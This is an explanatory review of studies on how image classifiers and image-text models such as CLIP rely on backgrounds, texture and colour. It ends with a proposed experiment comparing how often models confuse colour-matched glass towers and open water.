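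When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the object in the image, accuracy fell for all 18 image-text models they tested. The best model's accuracy dropped from 65.2% to 39.3%, and background errors rose to between 28% and 51% of all mistakes, depending on the model. Wolff and Wolff similarly found that texture had more influence when it covered more of the picture. Agarwal and colleagues credit carefully filtered training data with reducing reliance on backgrounds, but their results are mixed. A model trained on DataComp had the highest share of background errors, at 50.7%, compared with 38.2% for OpenAI's model with the same patch size.

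*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal for a stricter test. It pairs similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and trains a classifier on photographs that show each animal against only one background. The test photographs include the reverse combinations, which a classifier that relied on the background would get wrong.

### Scenes that share colours

Wang and colleagues also tested colour as a shortcut. They fine-tuned CLIP on nine object classes, each with a particular background colour in 80% of its training images, and tested it on images with the background colours swapped among the classes. Fine-tuning with captions made CLIP no more robust than ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named the background colour as well as the object. An image-text model can therefore learn to confuse objects because of a shared colour, but the researchers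 created this link deliberately and did not use natural scenes.

Doshi and colleagues came closer to testing whether models group images by surface appearance. They used anagram pairs, in which two pictures are made from the same pieces arranged differently, so the colours are identical and the local patterns almost so. In every layer, a ResNet-50 represented these pairs as more alike than two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, another image-text model, the pictures of the same animal were more alike, and sharing pieces no longer made two pictures more similar. This suggests that some newer models are less likely to group images by texture. It shows little about colour, because all the pictures are black paint on grey.

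Researchers could test the remaining claim by collecting photographs of glass towers and open water with closely matched colour histograms, and comparing how often a ResNet-50, a newer CNN and an image-text model confuse them. A more accurate model would probably confuse them less often just because it makes fewer mistakes overall. The comparison should therefore also include towers and water with clearly different colours, to measure how much matching the colours raises each model's confusion rate.
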